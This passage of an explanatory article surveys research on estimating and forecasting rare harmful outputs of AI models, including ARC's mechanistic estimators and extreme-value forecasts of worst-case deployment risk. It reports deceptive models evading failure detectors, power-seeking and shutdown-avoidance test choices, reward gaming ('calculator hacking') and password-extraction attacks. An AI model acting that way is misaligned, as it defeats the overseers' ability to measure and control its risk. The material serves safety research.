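The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it derives its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose an estimator's default estimate of a network's average output is zero, it has found no structure that explains the network's behaviour, and it checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. If the output is 1 every time, plain sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because it has found nothing in the network's structure to suggest that the other inputs also give 1. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concedes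 that "mechanistic" still has no clear definition.

The argument for the principle is that large deviations from a simple calculation happen for a reason. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs where a simple calculation predicts 50%, about 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. The reason might be that two parts of the circuit share inputs and so tend to agree. Or the output might depend on only ten input bits, so the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

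Matching plain sampling is a very low standard for rare failures. If a failure has probability p, plain sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about p/N, while always answering "zero" has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. With a million runs and a failure probability of one in a billion, an estimator that ignores the network completely would therefore meet the standard. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about a lock that opens on a single combination. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones, but the principle itself doesn't guarantee this.

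### Results for random networks

ARC's main results so far are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. The parameters are random, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The paper presents an algorithm that estimates the average output without running the network.

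The signal reaching each neuron in a wide layer is a sum of many small contributions, so it roughly follows a normal curve. If its mean is zero and its standard deviation is σ, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, the neuron's average output is

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

The algorithm does these calculations layer by layer, tracking how the neurons vary together. A normal curve also gives tail probabilities. If the final score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6, it exceeds 3 about three times in ten million.

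Small errors have large effects in the tail, though. If the standard deviation were really 0.66, the probability would be almost ten times higher. Wu and colleagues therefore track cumulants, a series of statistics in which the first two orders are means and covariances and the higher orders measure departures from the normal curve. When they track cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows.

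For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy requirement, the best version provably needs about n times less computation than plain sampling. The proof covers only neurons whose response is a polynomial. In experiments on more common networks with a width of 256, the best versions beat plain sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

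The results were most encouraging for rare events. Wu and colleagues used their algorithm to estimate how often the final score would exceed 3 in networks with four hidden layers, with about as much computing as 5,695 plain samples. With that many samples, plain sampling does worse than always answering "zero" when the probability is below one in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million. It did better than the other methods tested at probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

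The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar success on several purely mathematical problems, using methods competitive with sampling. One of these problems is estimating how often random settings of the variables satisfy a randomly chosen logical formula.

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that its algorithms still break down in deeper networks, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. Contestants' algorithms may run the network, but ARC strongly expects that the best ones won't.

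The first phase went against that expectation. According to *Predicting a network without running* (August 2026), by the contestant jamesrahenry, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the best published methods ran them on carefully chosen inputs. One team calculated that the standard formula method would have finished about fifth even if exact values had replaced all its approximations. Another found that neurons active on only one input in 1,000 had a disproportionate effect on later layers, and that ignoring slightly too many of them doubled the error.

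ARC's approach may still work for other shapes of network. In the contestant's own tests, formulas and sampling performed almost equally well at a width of 256 and a depth of 32, and in wider networks, formulas stayed ahead at greater depths. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, which should suit formulas much better. The contest is also about average outputs, whereas the advantage Wu and colleagues found was largest for rare outputs.

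### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. The harder step, following a network through training, is still to come, and it matters because nobody uses random networks for anything important. Training can make particular high-order combinations of neurons important, and the current algorithm ignores these. ARC hopes to build an explanation of the network that identifies which combinations to track, and to update it at every training step.

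If that worked, developers could train a model to reduce a calculated failure probability, so the model could learn to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the smaller network stopped being random.

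ARC's 2024 account describes a more basic problem with estimating one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the second computes h(x) again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but an estimator that can't analyze h(x) treats them as independent coin tosses and predicts a match half the time. A correct estimate would have to account for both layers doing the same calculation.

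Some probabilities may be practically impossible to calculate. For example, a model might misbehave only on inputs that solve a particular logical puzzle, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method can always tell whether such puzzles have solutions. Rough estimates are still possible. In one of ARC's examples, a puzzle has three conditions, each of which holds for 7/8 of random inputs. Treating the conditions as independent gives (7/8)³, or about 67%, while the exact figure is 62.5%. This method works well for randomly chosen puzzles but could fail badly if training had selected the puzzle.

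ARC answers that a training process that selects a harmful puzzle must use some information to do so, and an estimator that follows the training could use the same information. ARC conjectures that building the explanation should take no more computing than training the network, which would at most roughly double the total computing. It has made only partial progress on this conjecture, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights.

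Even an exact calculation would cover only the inputs and the definition of failure that somebody specified. Users' questions, unlike random inputs to an MLP, don't follow a known formula. Adding noise to the training data gives a wider range of inputs, though the failures it reveals may be unrealistic. A deceptive model might also misbehave only after an event that the developers haven't thought of. ARC doesn't yet know how to build a detector that recognises every catastrophe. If a model can identify which harmful actions the detector will miss, its estimated failure probability could be close to zero while the real one is high.

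## Forecasting the worst failure in deployment from a small test

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries may know how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer, but not how risky the worst of the next 100,000 will be. Importance sampling can measure tiny probabilities of harmful answers to queries the developer already has, but users will send queries that nobody tested. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test to riskier ones that are too rare to appear in it. Their method can give a forecast even if the test produced no harmful answers.

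### How the forecast works

The developer first measures each test query's elicitation probability, p. If the harmful answer is one fixed sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p exactly. Otherwise the developer samples many answers to the query and counts the harmful ones. Each p then becomes a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. A p of one in a million gives −2.63, a p of 50% gives 0.37 and a p of 99% gives 4.60. The inner logarithm spreads out probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. The outer one ensures that any forecast score, however high, converts back to a probability below 1.

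Next, the developer ranks the scores and estimates how rare each one is. In a test of m queries, the i-th highest score counts as one that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would reach. In a test of 1,000, the highest score therefore stands for the one-in-1,000 query, and the tenth highest for the one-in-100 query. The developer fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S = aψ + b

Here S is the share of queries that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

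ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

where Q(n) is the tail quantile, the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds.

On a straight line, the score rises by the same amount each time queries become ten times rarer, and −log p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has a p of 10⁻⁴. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold step multiplies it by two thirds:

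| Rarity of the query | −log₁₀ p | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (in the test) | 6 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (in the test) | 4 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

For a deployment of 100,000 queries, the forecast worst p is about 1.7%, more than 100 times the highest p in the test.

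Even a perfect line can't predict the worst query's p exactly, because which queries users send is partly luck. In this example, there is a 90% chance that the worst of 100,000 queries has a p between 0.7% and 9%.

### Why extreme value theory suggests a line

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random values, much as the central limit theorem describes their sum. By its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maximum settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family covers heavy tails such as the Pareto, the reverse Weibull family covers values with an upper limit, and the Gumbel family covers many of the tails in between. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

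S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β) for large x

so ln S ≈ (μ − x)/β, which is a straight line with slope −1/β.

Jones and colleagues expect scores to be in the Gumbel family because of an analogy with training. When developers train language models on more data, the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training. Choosing the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p for the riskiest query might fall the same way as n grows. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it.

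A distribution in the Gumbel family also doesn't necessarily have a tail that stays straight over a long distance. The normal distribution is in this family, and its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values are 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. The line through those points gives 4.62 for the one-in-100,000 value, but the true value is 4.26.

### Three measures of deployment risk

A developer can use the tail quantiles to forecast three things. The first is worst-query risk, the highest p among n queries, which the method forecasts as Q(n). It matters most when an attacker can find the worst query and repeat it. If that query has a p of 1.7%, the attacker would need about 60 attempts on average to cause a failure.

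Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. To forecast it, the developer finds the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold. The forecast frequency is one query in n, or about one in 2.4 billion in the example.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

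If the line in the example holds throughout, this is about 12% for 100,000 queries, seven times the worst-query risk.

### Tests on requests for dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 chemical and biological hazards. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each. In most tests, p was the probability that the model under test would give one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

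They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the method's line depends only on the ten riskiest. The table gives the average errors as factors, converted from orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times too high or low | 235 times |
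| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of 47, so the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 100-fold with 100 queries to 22-fold with 1,000. According to Anthropic's summary, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

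These errors matter less than their size suggests, because most of the probabilities were tiny. A model that can word the same information in thousands of ways will almost never produce a particular sentence. Confusing 10⁻²⁰ with 10⁻²³ makes no practical difference, and the average error in p itself was below two percentage points.

The direction of the errors matters more, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so it usually erred towards caution.

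In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key term, in whatever wording. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When a deployment query had a probability above 50% of producing such an answer and no test query did, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. But this method required sampling at least a million answers.

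Importance sampling could reduce the computation needed, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also proposes using its more precise estimates of p in these forecasts. Angell and colleagues have already combined importance sampling with forecasting, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%. This is much easier than forecasting for a deployment a hundred times larger than the test, especially because a random split puts rewordings of almost every request in both groups.

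### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

The method also works, to some extent, when nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job, such as sales or medical assistant, and a personality. They then asked it 107 multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asked for help, and the model could either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies from scratch. Here p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer.

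The forecasts of the highest p were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. They were too low about a quarter of the time, while the baseline was too low about nine times in ten. Their advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the forecasts were wrong by 14 points and the baseline by 18. When each system prompt was scored on groups of ten questions instead of one, the forecasts had no clear advantage.

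The multiple-choice format is the main weakness of these results. A model that picks "create new policies" from two options may not seek power when it is free to choose what to do, and p is probably much larger with two options than it would be in open-ended work.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error in the worst-query forecast into three main terms:

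forecast score − actual worst score ≈ T + C − G

T is noise from ranking the test scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies by chance. The score has about a 10% chance of being rarer than one in 10,000 and a 5% chance of being more common than one in 333. The distribution of this noise is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor.

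With ten scores and the usual estimates of their rarity, ranking noise also makes the fitted line too steep on average, so forecast scores rise too fast as queries get rarer. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the test will on average match the worst query of a deployment 4.6 times larger than the one being forecast. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, and why the overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias but leave the random variation. At the sizes in one of their experiments, no forecast that used only the ten highest scores and scaled with them could cut the mean squared noise by much more than half.

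C comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries get rarer, as in the normal distribution, and too low if they rise faster.

G comes from rare kinds of query missing from the test. Missing mass measures the same gap for training data. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The line then describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low. A better curve can't help if the scores of ordinary queries carry no information about the trick.

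On natural data, the method's forecasts can be too high or too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to the length of chatbot replies and to an automatic toxicity rating, its forecasts were too high on average. They suspect that these scores level off near an upper limit while the method's line continues past it.

The method underestimated a risk closer to a real failure, the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The test used 85,601 user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and covered six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For all eleven, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for at least some sizes of deployment. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the median forecast was too low by a factor of between 5 (Gemma 3 1B) and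 246 (Gemma 3 27B), with no consistent trend as models got larger.

A test of 44 prompts is smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, and reporting each model's worst size makes the method look worse. An offensive first word is also a poor measure of how harmful the whole reply is. But the prompts came from real users, and the method erred by underestimating the risk.

### Training a model to fail predictably

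Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They take a large set of inputs and repeatedly split it at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. The line from the test set gives a forecast for each of the highest deployment scores, and the squared errors become the training loss:

L = Σ wⱼ · (forecast for rank j − actual score at rank j)²

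The weights wⱼ make each order of magnitude of deployment size count equally. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce L, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour. Conditional value at risk and similar objectives lower the worst losses but are not designed to make them predictable.

A model could also reduce L by becoming more dangerous, for example by raising the test scores until the line reaches the worst deployment scores. This happened in an experiment where the model had to keep a password secret and was trained without a safeguard. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

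Their safeguard blocks any part of a training step that would reduce the forecast error by raising an input's risk score. Scores may still rise, because all the inputs share the same parameters and a change that lowers one score may raise another. They therefore also measured the risk after training.

In the password game, Qwen3-0.6B had a secret password in its instructions and received prompts designed to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text that an algorithm had optimised to break the original model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. In the second experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of them. The risk score was how far the agent's expected result fell short of the best possible one.

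The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and layouts. Calibration means adjusting forecasts after they are made, based on past errors.

| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the forecast error | 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | 75 | 52 |
| Training directly to lower risk | less than 6 | 15 |
| The same, with calibration | less than 6 | 26 |
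| Calibration alone | less than 6 | 6 |

In the password game, the typical forecast error fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. On the grid, training directly to lower risk improved the raw forecast as much as training on the forecast error did. Training on the forecast error gave better forecasts there only after calibration, but it also reduced the worst case more, to less than a third of its original value.

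The 60-fold improvement in the password result is less useful than it sounds, because both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, even a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a million would do no harm. An accurate forecast is more useful for a model that is still somewhat risky.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a version that changes the model as little as possible. It allows scores that have fallen below their original values to rise back to them, but penalises scores that rise above those values. It also discourages the model from merely moving the scores in the tail closer together. On the toxic prompts, this version reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

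An earlier attempt on the toxic prompts shows how training on a risk score can go wrong. The forecasts improved and offensive first words became extremely rare, but in the models checked, most replies to ordinary prompts had turned into strings of asterisks. A model could also learn to leak a password later in its reply, where a score based on the first word would miss it. In a test for this using 8,064 longer replies from Qwen3-4B, the original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none, which puts the trained model's leak rate on such prompts below about one in 2,700.

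Nobody has yet shown that this training works on a leading model. The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and their language model scores covered only one word. They optimised the hardest password prompts against the original models, so the results don't show how well the trained models would resist new attacks. In Go, programs that had learned to resist earlier attackers lost to new ones. The method also requires scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training, so it makes most sense for developers who will later need many forecasts from small tests.

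### When deployment queries differ from test queries

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this by drawing the test queries from the mildest kind of password prompt and the deployment queries from the other kinds. The typical error in the original model's forecast rose from a factor of about 57 to about 5,000, and nearly all the forecasts were too low. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error to a factor of about five, but this required samples of the deployment prompts.

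The forecast can be far off even when the deployment queries look similar to the test queries. Suppose two in every 100,000 deployment queries use a new trick that always works, and the rest are exactly like the test. By most measures the two distributions are almost identical, but the one-in-100,000 query now has a p of 100%, compared with the forecast of 1.7% in the earlier example. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two standard measures of the difference between distributions can be arbitrarily small even when the gap in the tail is arbitrarily large.

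A developer can allow for a shift between the test and deployment if they know a limit on how much more common risky queries will be. If queries that score above any high threshold are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, a forecast for ten times as many queries covers the difference. In the example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 6.5%. This limit is hard to know because new tricks may not appear in the test at all.

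Real conversations are the most obvious source of realistic test queries. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

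Williams and colleagues found that most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users wrote. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So conversations from one release may be a reasonable guide to the next, at least for average rates. The study provides little evidence about much rarer failures, because its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about three cases in 100,000.

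The probability of rare, extreme outputs can depend strongly on the choice of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often artificial prompts make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Even for the same model, the estimates varied substantially with the method of generating prompts.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the line as new queries arrive. This would reveal a gradual shift while the highest scores were still low. It would give less warning of an attacker who studies the model and finds a trick that works the first time.
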